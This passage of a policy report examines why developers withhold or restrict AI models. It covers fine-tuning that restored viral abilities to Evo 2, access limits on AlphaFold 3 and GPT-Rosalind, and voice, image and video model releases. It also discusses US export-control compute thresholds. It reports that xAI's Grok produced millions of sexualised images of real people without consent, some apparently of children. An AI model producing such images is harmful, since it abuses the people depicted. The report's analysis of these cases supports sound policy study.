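| Recognising mutations that help a virus evade immunity (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Black and colleagues | About 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a specialised tool |
| Ranking mutations in human viruses by their effect (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Wei and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.164 | Close to a protein model trained with viral data |

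Fine-tuning clearly changed the model but did not make it good at these tasks. The difference between 3.55 and 3.73 was not statistically significant, and a score of 0.59 is only a little better than guessing. Wei and colleagues write that their findings do not show a real-world threat from Evo 2 today. Neither study tested the 40-billion-parameter version, which might recover more ability or cost more to restore.

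Wei and colleagues also found that leaving out the viral genomes made some of the knowledge harder to get at but did not remove it. By reading the model's internal activity instead of its ordinary output, they ranked mutations about as well (0.159) without any fine-tuning. Evo 2 had probably learned general patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses.

The two studies can help a developer decide how much data to withhold. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species of a group of closely related viruses. After less than an hour on one chip, the model handled the missing species as well as harmless DNA from its original training. When they held out a more distant group, performance improved by about 20% in one virus family and not significantly in another. Excluding one notorious virus therefore achieves little if its close relatives are available. But a developer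 can get most of the benefit without removing every virus. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' mid-sized models, the broadest exclusion removed 42 times as much data as an exclusion limited to human viruses, but caused only about 1.6 times the loss in performance.

Undoing an exclusion also requires less and less skill. Righetti and colleagues report that an AI engineer with no background in biology repeated the main result of Black and colleagues over a weekend, using an AI coding assistant for the hard parts. They judge that Evo 2 poses a low risk even after such fine-tuning, because other public models already outperform it on some of the same tasks.

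That is a good argument that publishing Evo 2 did little harm, but it also means excluding the data prevented little. Data exclusion would matter most for a future model that was far better with viruses than anything else available, but people who wanted to misuse such a model would also have the strongest reason to pay for the fine-tuning.

### AlphaFold 3: a website first, then code for academics

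Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing its code or weights. Scientists could use it through a website. The Decoder reported that the website limited them to ten predictions a day, barred commercial use, and did not let them model how a protein interacts with a potential drug.

DeepMind gave a commercial reason. It initially said the website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints a *Nature* report. Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs. In January, four months before the announcement, it had signed partnerships, valued by BioWorld at $3 billion, with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis.

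Talk of biosecurity came mainly from the journal, which had to explain why it had published a paper without the code. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* quotes the journal's reference to biosecurity and ethical challenges. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay on the website of an American society of biochemists, says that the journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, seemed to give reporters the same explanation. The essay also reports that a search found no statement from DeepMind citing biosecurity as a reason for the limits.

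DeepMind's John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, told the press that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and found the marginal biosecurity risks "far outweighed" by the benefits to science, GEN reports. If DeepMind believed this, it had little safety reason to withhold the code.

Scientists complained that nobody could reproduce AlphaFold 3's results, and DeepMind quickly promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024, for non-commercial use only. Academics could request the weights through a form. The wait for approval was two to three days, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a post by Goddard (2024) to a university mailing list. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaFold 3* described the arrangement as a compromise between scientific and commercial needs.

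The limits themselves also suggest a commercial motive. They reportedly kept out companies and blocked work on potential drugs, which is where Isomorphic Labs makes its money. If DeepMind had been worried mainly about weapons, it would probably have restricted work on viruses and toxins instead. The arrangement may have had some safety value, since the limit on drug-like molecules might also have hindered someone designing a poison, and a website lets its owner watch for misuse. But DeepMind did not defend it on those grounds. On this evidence, commercial interest was the main reason for AlphaFold 3's limits, and safety was a secondary benefit at most.

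The restrictions gave Isomorphic Labs only a short lead. According to Righetti and colleagues, three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a more powerful successor, IsoDDE, and kept it private. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that the company had no plans to reveal the "secret sauce".

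The companies discuss misuse much more in their later statements. In *Our approach to bioresilience*, a joint statement published by Google DeepMind in July 2026, they say they want to keep "threat actors" from misusing their models and are giving trusted researchers access to DeepMind's latest systems. Isomorphic Labs also set up a unit to use IsoDDE on behalf of governments and non-profit organisations during outbreaks. The concern about misuse may well be sincere, since biology models had improved a great deal by then, but it can't explain a restriction that DeepMind had justified on commercial grounds two years earlier.

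### GPT-Rosalind: fewer refusals for vetted customers

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a language model that reasons in ordinary text and operates scientific software, on 16 April 2026. It combines some of the uses of a chatbot and a biology model. OpenAI has not published its size. The company says in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that it wants to give the model to the scientists best placed to improve human health, "while maintaining strong safeguards against biological misuse".

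At first only business customers in the United States could apply. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and staff to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI immediately released one part of the product to the public, a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

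The system card for the next version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, shows that the model was not set apart by being more dangerous. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, its general-purpose model, and rated both High for biological and chemical risk. The specialised model did better on practical laboratory questions, scoring 63.2% against 55.8%, but worse at troubleshooting virology experiments, a task closer to the feared misuse. On a test of DNA design, it fell well short of the level OpenAI had set as significant, which was beating a freely available method 80% of the time.

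OpenAI calls vetted access the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and it does not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model writes them. The model should still refuse requests that would clearly help someone make a biological weapon.

This makes sense for legitimate biologists, whose ordinary questions can be flagged as dangerous by a filter. It also makes safety depend more on the vetting. A dishonest employee of an approved company, or a thief with an employee's password, would get fewer refusals than a member of the public using GPT-5.5. OpenAI tries to limit this risk by requiring customers to control their own staff's access, looking for signs of misuse afterwards, and reserving the right to withdraw the model. Such monitoring might catch a long project, but it could be too late to stop someone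 who needs only one answer.

OpenAI has since extended access to US government and allied teams that work on public health and biodefence (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). On 11 September it took the model out of preview and opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two levels of access that existed by late 2026. Discovery, for everyday scientific work, uses the existing Rosalind 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research, for work at the frontier of biology, includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires separate approval. University laboratories in the United States can apply through their own plan.

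### Most biology models have no safeguards

GPT-Rosalind, Evo 2 and ESM3 are unusual in having any documented protection. Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had a documented safeguard, and more than half of those were leading general-purpose language models. Excluding those language models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models, and developers had filtered the training data for only about six of them.

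Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for only 2.5% of the models and a test of risky abilities for 2.3%. Universities produce most biology models, and researchers in the field usually share their work. Developers had published the code needed to run 58% of the models and the weights of 23%, while only 3.8% were available solely through an API. The largest biology models used about a hundredth of the training compute of leading language models, so a rule based on compute alone would miss them.

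Many biology models have no obvious connection to pathogens, and Epoch AI could count only what developers had written down, so these figures do not mean that almost every biology model is an unguarded hazard. An index of 57 state-of-the-art tools by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is a better guide to the share that needs protection. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index rated 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they needed a closer look. Several of the red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

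RAND is now building a public observatory to track new tools, with a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models. That would help small university laboratories, which are unlikely to have a testing staff comparable to OpenAI's. But use of the calculator will be voluntary, and RAND does not intend it to certify that a model is safe.

### Proposals to control access to models and data

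Righetti and colleagues conclude that developers of powerful biology models should verify who their users are instead of relying on data exclusion alone. Maiwald and colleagues likewise suggest that developers may need to control access to the models or to the data needed to train them on dangerous tasks. They also describe a newer technique that might make vetted access easier. During training, a developer steers the hazardous knowledge into a small, separate part of the model, which can then be removed. This gives the developer a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. Fine-tuning could still be a problem even if the developer published only the reduced model.

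An international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter rules for the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Righetti and colleagues describe a proposal for graded "Biosecurity Data Levels". Researchers who wanted the most worrying new datasets would have to prove their identity and get approval for their intended use.

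Controlling data makes economic sense because a misuser who can afford the computing to train a model usually cannot afford to repeat the experiments that produced its data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. The protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion.

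Maiwald and colleagues' results offer some support. Their models needed data from a given family of viruses to perform well on that family, and did not readily gain the skill from data on others. Restricting new data on one dangerous family could therefore work without affecting research on the rest. But it could not withdraw data already in public databases, and data from those databases restored the filtered models' abilities.

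Many scientists have good reasons to resist these restrictions. Researchers criticised the first release of AlphaFold 3 because they could not check its results, and they could not have done so through a website with a daily limit. Scientists also build on each other's models. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, and 58 of those started from the ESM-2 protein models. Hosted access does not normally allow that kind of work, and OpenAI forbids its Rosalind customers from building the model into products for outside users.

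Secrecy also slows scientists who want to improve on a result. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, called Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE a major advance but told *Nature* that "we know nothing of the details". His complaint applies more strongly to Isomorphic Labs, which is keeping a commercial method secret, than it would to a developer that withheld one dangerous function and explained the rest.

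Developers could answer part of the objection by applying managed access only to tools like the 13 that the index rated red. Most of the field could then stay open, and academics might accept a wait of a few days, like the one for AlphaFold 3's weights. But they would still depend on someone else to decide who deserves access. OpenAI's separate plan for university laboratories, for example, covers only the United States, although an outbreak may start anywhere.

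Managed access comes too late for tools that people have already downloaded. Righetti and colleagues therefore put more weight on the step where a design is made into physical DNA. They want DNA synthesis companies to be legally required to screen orders, which would work the same way whether the design came from a restricted model, an open one or no model.

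## Voice, image and video models: impersonation and abuse as grounds for withholding

Developers worry that large numbers of unskilled people will use voice, image and video models to harm a few victims each, for example by imitating a relative on the phone to get money, whereas the main fear about biology models is that a few skilled people could do enormous harm. The big companies' safety frameworks leave out most of the harms from voice, image and video models, so there is rarely a published level of ability at which a developer must withhold one. Developers have decided case by case, often giving their reasons in a paragraph of a blog post.

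### Voice models that developers withheld

A voice-cloning model uses a short recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like that person reading a given text. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes one such model, Voice Engine, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the sound matches how the speaker in a 15-second sample would probably say the words. The model needs no further training for each new speaker, so cloning a stranger's voice takes no more skill than cloning one's own.

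In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a similar model that could copy a speaking style from two seconds of audio. Compared with VALL-E, Microsoft's leading model at the time, it made fewer word errors (1.9% against 5.9%) and sounded more like the original speaker. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) attributes the decision to withhold the model and its code to "the potential risks of misuse". The Independent noticed that Meta did not point to specific harms. Meta did publish a paper describing the method and a classifier for telling Voicebox's output from real speech.

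The Stack contrasted this with Meta's decision four months earlier to share its LLaMA language models with researchers under a non-commercial licence. Meta may have thought speech was more dangerous than text, or it may have learned from LLaMA how hard it is to control who has the weights. Its announcement doesn't favour either explanation.

Amazon decided in February 2024 not to open-source its speech model "as a precautionary measure", according to *BASE TTS* (2024). Microsoft was more specific about the dangers of VALL-E 2, a successor to VALL-E that it described as matching human speech on two standard sets of recordings. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* warns that the model could be used to fool systems that identify people by voice or to impersonate a particular speaker. Microsoft had no plans to put the model into a product or give the public access. It wrote that any use on real-world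 speakers should include a way to make sure the speakers approve and a detector for synthetic speech.

OpenAI gave the fullest account of why it withheld a voice model. In March 2024 it previewed Voice Engine but did not release it widely, citing risks that were "especially top of mind in an election year". About a month earlier, the US Federal Communications Commission had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) says that the small group of partners with access needed the original speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. Before any broad release, it wanted services to verify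 that speakers were knowingly adding their voices, and to keep a "no-go voice list" that blocks imitations of prominent people.

But Voice Engine was already in public use. It had powered ChatGPT's voice feature since September 2023 and six preset voices in OpenAI's API since that November. Professional actors had recorded the samples, and users could not supply others. OpenAI was therefore withholding only the ability to choose whom to imitate. That restriction fits the stated danger much better than Meta's, because it blocked impersonation while leaving ordinary text-to-speech available. But it also kept people outside OpenAI's partner group from using voice cloning for good purposes. Doctors in Rhode Island, who were among the partners, had used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had recorded for a school project.

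### What other companies sold or published

People could use other companies' services to clone a voice without waiting for OpenAI. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, assessed six of these services in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript required users to record a consent statement, but the testers thought this was easy to get around.

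By January 2026, models that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech were also available to download. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, announced the models under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) independently compared Qwen3-TTS with three other cloning models. It was the most intelligible but did worse on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. The kind of speech, such as a meeting or an emotional passage, explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of model. A clone that is convincing when it reads an audiobook might therefore fail in a panicked phone call, and a single quality score would be a poor basis for a release threshold.

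Open models do not seem far behind closed ones at copying a voice. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a test with noisy samples, which are probably what a fraudster would have. The open model Dots.TTS scored 76.7% for similarity to the speaker, and the newer Qwen model scored 76.1%. ElevenLabs' model, with its noise removal switched on, scored much lower.

Some developers name the same hazards as Microsoft but still release their models or plan to, so the hazards a developer names are a poor guide to whether it will withhold a model. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) warns of impersonation, fraud and disinformation, but the model is public, and the report urges anyone building a product with it to consider watermarks and consent checks. *AudioCALM* (2026) promises a release under a licence that forbids cloning people without consent, but concedes that a licence alone will not stop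 someone determined to misuse the model.

The French company Mistral released only part of Voxtral TTS in 2026. It published the weights with 20 preset voices but left out the encoder, which converts a new recording into a form the model can use. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, confirms that attempts to clone a voice with the public weights fail. A skilled user might train a replacement encoder, but that is much harder than ignoring a licence. Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* gives no safety reason for the omission and directs people who want custom voices to the company's paid platform. In October, Mistral deprecated the model in favour of a newer one.

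OpenAI widened access to voice cloning slowly. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access but limited it to eligible customers "to ensure safe use". The limit remained in autumn 2026, after OpenAI had launched its newer voice model, GPT-Live-1, in the API. Customers must apply through the sales team, and the speaker must record a set consent phrase in a voice that matches the sample. Every API customer can create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI tells them not to ask for a named person's voice. OpenAI's guide to custom voices does not mention the no-go list the company had recommended in 2024.

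| Model or service in 2026 | Weights | Who can clone a voice | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI custom voices | Private | Eligible customers | A spoken consent phrase that matches the sample |
| xAI custom voices | Private | Customers in the United States | Not available in Illinois |
| Alania-2, instant clones | Private | Users of the service | The user's own statement that the speaker consents |
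| Alania-2, professional clones | Private | Users of the service | A live reading that matches the speaker |
| Voxtral TTS | Published without the encoder | Users of Mistral's platform | Use of the platform |
| Qwen3-TTS | Published | Anyone | None that Alibaba can enforce |

xAI's conditions come from a June copy of its documentation by Tech Dev Notes (2026). xAI probably set its condition on Illinois to avoid lawsuits, since the state has an unusually strict law on biometric data and a cloned voice is no more dangerous there than elsewhere. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish speech model, acknowledges that the user's word is the only safeguard against misuse of instant clones, and that the service does not yet watermark its audio.

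### VibeVoice: withdrawal after publication

On 25 August 2025, about a year after VALL-E 2, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate conversations of up to 90 minutes among as many as four speakers. On 5 September it announced that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) does not describe those uses or give their number.

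In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in a copy of the project by Microsoft (2025), the company said it would keep the code offline "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody who publishes a model's weights can meet that standard, and Microsoft dropped it from the later notice.

By then the withdrawal could do little, because volunteers had made a backup on 4 September, as Microsoft's licence allowed. The vibevoice-community (2025) page offers the code and weights of the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, instructions for cloning voices from audio samples, and unofficial tools for fine-tuning. In August 2026 the vibevoice account on Hugging Face still had a version of the larger model for download. In May 2026 Microsoft's own project page still linked to the weights of the smaller model, which can also clone voices.

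Another copy, *vibevoice-models*, lists Microsoft's protections as a spoken disclaimer in the audio, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests, and states that all are "baked into the released weights". The log cannot be, because recording requests takes separate software, and anyone with an audio editor can cut out the spoken disclaimer.

In December 2025, Microsoft published a smaller real-time model with fixed voices. Like Mistral, it had removed voice cloning before release. Microsoft had said that real-world use of VALL-E 2 would need a check on the speaker's consent. The original VibeVoice is harder to reconcile with that position, because anyone can download and run it without such a check.

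### Imagen and Stable Diffusion

Two developers made opposite decisions about image models within three months of each other. In May 2022, Google described Imagen, which turned written descriptions into realistic pictures and outscored OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of image quality. Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) gives misuse for harassment and misinformation as one reason, but spends more space on the model's faults:

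- Google had trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. An audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in it.
- In a preliminary assessment, the model tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.
- It drew people less well than other subjects. Raters preferred its picture to the real photograph 39.5% of the time overall and 43.9% when no people were involved, where 50% would mean they could not choose between them.

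As a model improves, some of these reasons weaken and others grow stronger. Better pictures of people, for example, would have removed one of Google's objections to releasing Imagen but made harassment easier. Google set no level of quality or bias at which it would release the model, so readers could not tell which reason would outweigh the other. It later offered Imagen's successors as hosted products and marked their output with an invisible watermark.

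Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model had learned from parts of LAION-5B, the larger successor to the collection that worried Google. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two protections: a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a filter for unwanted images with settings that users could "readily" adjust. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so many gaming computers could run it. In a submission to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) said it released models openly "to promote access for all".

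Before Stable Diffusion's official release, people on 4chan used the leaked weights to make nude images, according to ActuIA, which also reports that users could switch the filter off. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, trained on data from which it had removed sexual images. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version also made it harder to produce pictures of celebrities. These changes were a stronger protection than the filter, but anyone could keep using the old version.

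Stability AI still publishes models. Its *Stable Safety* argues that openness lets researchers and authorities "look under the hood", and says the company's most capable models come with a licence that prohibits unlawful or exploitative use. Google's paper on Imagen had also acknowledged the value of outside audits.

### Sora and consent to a likeness

OpenAI handled video much as it had handled voice. It showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, but at first gave access only to some artists and filmmakers and to testers looking for misinformation, hateful content and bias. It released the model to paying ChatGPT users that December. OpenAI blocked sexual deepfakes and initially let only a small group upload pictures of people, the function that made impersonation easiest.

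The delay did not keep the technology from the public, because the Chinese company Tencent published the weights of its own video generator, HunyuanVideo, a few days before Sora went on sale.

OpenAI released Sora 2 with a social app in September 2025. The model was better at generating realistic scenes and could insert a real person into a video. People had to record themselves before anyone could use their likeness this way, but OpenAI allowed videos of dead historical figures, who could not consent. In October it stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, though it still offers image generation in ChatGPT.

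### Grok and sexual images

The worst documented case involved xAI's chatbot Grok, a hosted model with weak safeguards. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, often women who had posted the pictures themselves. Grok posted the resulting images as public replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. The 3 million includes pictures of adults in swimwear and underwear. The group did not establish how many people had consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

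On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to trace, but it also made the function a paid feature. After governments objected and regulators opened investigations, xAI announced in mid-January that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes still got sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

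xAI did not say that Grok had crossed a threshold of ability, and software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years. Public pressure and the law brought about the change. The EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps, with effect from 2 December 2026, in a rule that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban concerns what an application does, so it also reaches small, cheap models that fall outside the companies' frameworks.

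### Whether withholding reduced abuse

No direct measurement shows that withholding Voicebox, VALL-E 2 or Voice Engine prevented fraud. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to imposter scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that figure does not separate out scams that used cloned voices. No one appears to have counted frauds according to which model produced the voice. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, a security company that sells fraud detection, told Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that the pace and believability of such scams had "fundamentally changed", but this was his impression rather than a measured rate.

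Withholding Voice Engine seems to have had little effect on voice fraud. A criminal who could not get it in 2025 could clone a voice by ticking a box at one of the four services that Consumer Reports criticised, and since January 2026 could download Qwen3-TTS. Another cloning service would therefore have added little marginal risk. The delay might have helped if society had used it to prepare. OpenAI did urge banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but it published no measure of whether banks did so.

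The evidence for images is better, and it suggests that publishing weights contributed to abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month to a single dark-web forum. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. The charity reported that offenders favoured open models, which they could run on their own computers and adapt without supervision. Google's decision to withhold Imagen could not prevent this abuse once Stable Diffusion was available. If Stability AI had also withheld its model, offenders would have had to wait for another open one, though perhaps not for long.

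Grok's image function complicates the marginal-risk argument because, for this kind of abuse, how many people can easily reach a tool matters at least as much as whether it exists somewhere. Nearly equivalent tools were already available to anyone who looked for them, so by that argument one more should have done little extra harm. But xAI put the function in front of X's huge audience, made it as easy to use as writing a reply, and delivered the pictures to the victims' own followers. Most people who used it would probably never have installed an image model at home. A company with hundreds of millions of users can therefore reduce harm by withholding a function that specialists can already get elsewhere, though a small laboratory that withholds the same function may achieve almost nothing.

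## How export-control rules define a controllable AI model

Export-control law must specify in advance which items need government permission to leave the country, whereas a developer can examine a model before choosing its reasons for withholding it. A company that misreads the legal definition can face prosecution, so exporters need to be able to check whether an item meets it. The United States published such a definition for AI models in January 2025, and China proposed one in October 2026.

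### How a control list works

A control list is a catalogue of numbered entries, each describing an item by its properties. In US law, the number is called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). A typical entry is 3A090.a in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. The entry covers chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their "performance density" is also high enough. An engineer can calculate both figures from a chip's specifications without guessing how a buyer will use it.

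The entry only identifies the item. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. This provision doesn't require a licence if the computing is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

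Other entries define an item by what it does instead of how powerful it is. Entry 4E001.c, which sets no minimum speed or size, covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly, software designed to get past a device's defences and take its data or make it run someone else's instructions. Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so the entry exempts vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents. To apply that exemption, officials have to establish why someone shared the technology, which is harder to check than speed or size.

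A general-purpose AI model doesn't suit a control-list entry based on either purpose or technical specifications. Anthropic did not design Mythos Preview for hacking, so an entry based on purpose would fit it badly, and a model has no specification sheet showing how much it would help someone make a weapon. The US rule of January 2025 used a number as a proxy for ability.

### What US entry 4E091 covered

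Entry 4E091 covered the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. The rule includes a method for counting these operations. Passing one piece of training data forward through a simple model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

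For example, training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26, and the weights would be covered.

Fine-tuning counted towards the total, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages. The entry also covered developers who might avoid the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one. If unpublished data from a single model accounted for more than 10% of the training operations, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the weights of the model that generated the data were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too.

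Two exclusions narrowed the entry considerably. The first was the published exclusion, which took a model's weights out of control once they were public, however much computing had gone into them. It extended to models that other people built from published weights, as long as they did not add too much training. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the amount needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

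The rule's other exclusion was for closed models weaker than the best open one. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same marginal-risk argument that developers use, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was available to download.

The entry's text did not quite match that reasoning, however, because it compared the models' training compute instead of their scores. Officials would estimate how many operations it takes to train a model as capable as the best published one, and any closed model trained with fewer was exempt. An unusually efficient closed model could therefore have been exempt even if it was better than any published model. The bureau also stipulated that the estimate should not fall as training methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it.

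The table applies the entry to invented models. Matching the best published model is assumed to take 9 × 10^25 operations in every row except the last.

| Model | Covered by 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 9 × 10^25 operations, expert at hacking | No | Below the line, and the entry did not consider skills |
| Closed, 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Above the line |
| The same model after its developer publishes the weights | No | Published exclusion |
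| Published model of 9 × 10^25, plus 2 × 10^25 of private fine-tuning | No | Above the line in total, but within the fine-tuning limit |
| The same published model, plus 3 × 10^25 of private fine-tuning | Yes | Exceeds the fine-tuning limit |
| Closed, 2 × 10^25, half of it on private data from an unpublished model of 9 × 10^25 | Yes | The other model's training counts too |
| Closed, 1.2 × 10^26, when matching the best published model takes 1.5 × 10^26 | No | Exclusion for weaker closed models |

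### Who could receive the weights

An exporter needed a licence to send covered weights anywhere in the world. The bureau would presume approval for exports to 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, and refusal for all other destinations.

Most companies from these places would not have had to apply for a licence, because an exception covered companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners. They could receive the weights at home and at their sites in most other countries, but not in Macau or the countries that the bureau treats as being of concern, such as China. The recipient had to take specified security measures against theft. The exception depended on the company's ownership as well as its location, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany could not use it.

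The bureau also claimed authority over some models that foreign companies trained abroad. A closed model's weights were subject to US rules if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations and used advanced chips covered by US export law. The bureau believed nobody could train a model of that size without such chips.

The rule placed no new restrictions on using models through an app or API. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting people around the world use the models. Like developers who favor hosted access, it reasoned that whoever holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards. It warned that a terrorist group that obtained a leading model's weights could gain permanent access to all its capabilities.

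### Why the government used compute as a proxy

The bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute used in training. For a given design, more compute generally produces a better model.

Compute also has the practical advantage that developers set a compute budget before training starts, so they can tell months ahead whether a model will need a licence. Tests of dangerous abilities have to wait until the model exists, and their results depend on who runs them and with what tools. For example, OpenAI's own security staff and the outside lab Irregular got noticeably different impressions of Astra's hacking ability.

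The bureau set the line at 10^26 for two reasons. It judged that requiring a licence for models below the line would be ineffective, because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, which would be trained above the line and which hardly anyone had yet seen, to "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. The bureau accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

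An earlier US rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, set a separate threshold for biology models. It required developers to report to the government on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of that. The order did not require licences, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Entry 4E091 had a single threshold for all models, so it would not have covered even a very capable biology model if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

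### How the US rule ended

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but announced that month that it would rescind it. It did not formally do so until November 2026, when it confirmed in a new rule that the earlier one "has never been enforced". The entry was therefore still formally on the list in June 2026, when the government issued its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

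The bureau never enforced 4E091, so nobody knows how many licences companies would have requested, or whether officials could have agreed on how much compute it takes to match the best open model.

The November rule focuses on the computing power used to train and run models. Besides restricting foreign data centres, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from the chip licence requirement if they meet reporting rules. Chip controls can slow a foreign developer that wants to train its own model, but they don't cover the finished weights of an American model.

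### China's draft of October 2026

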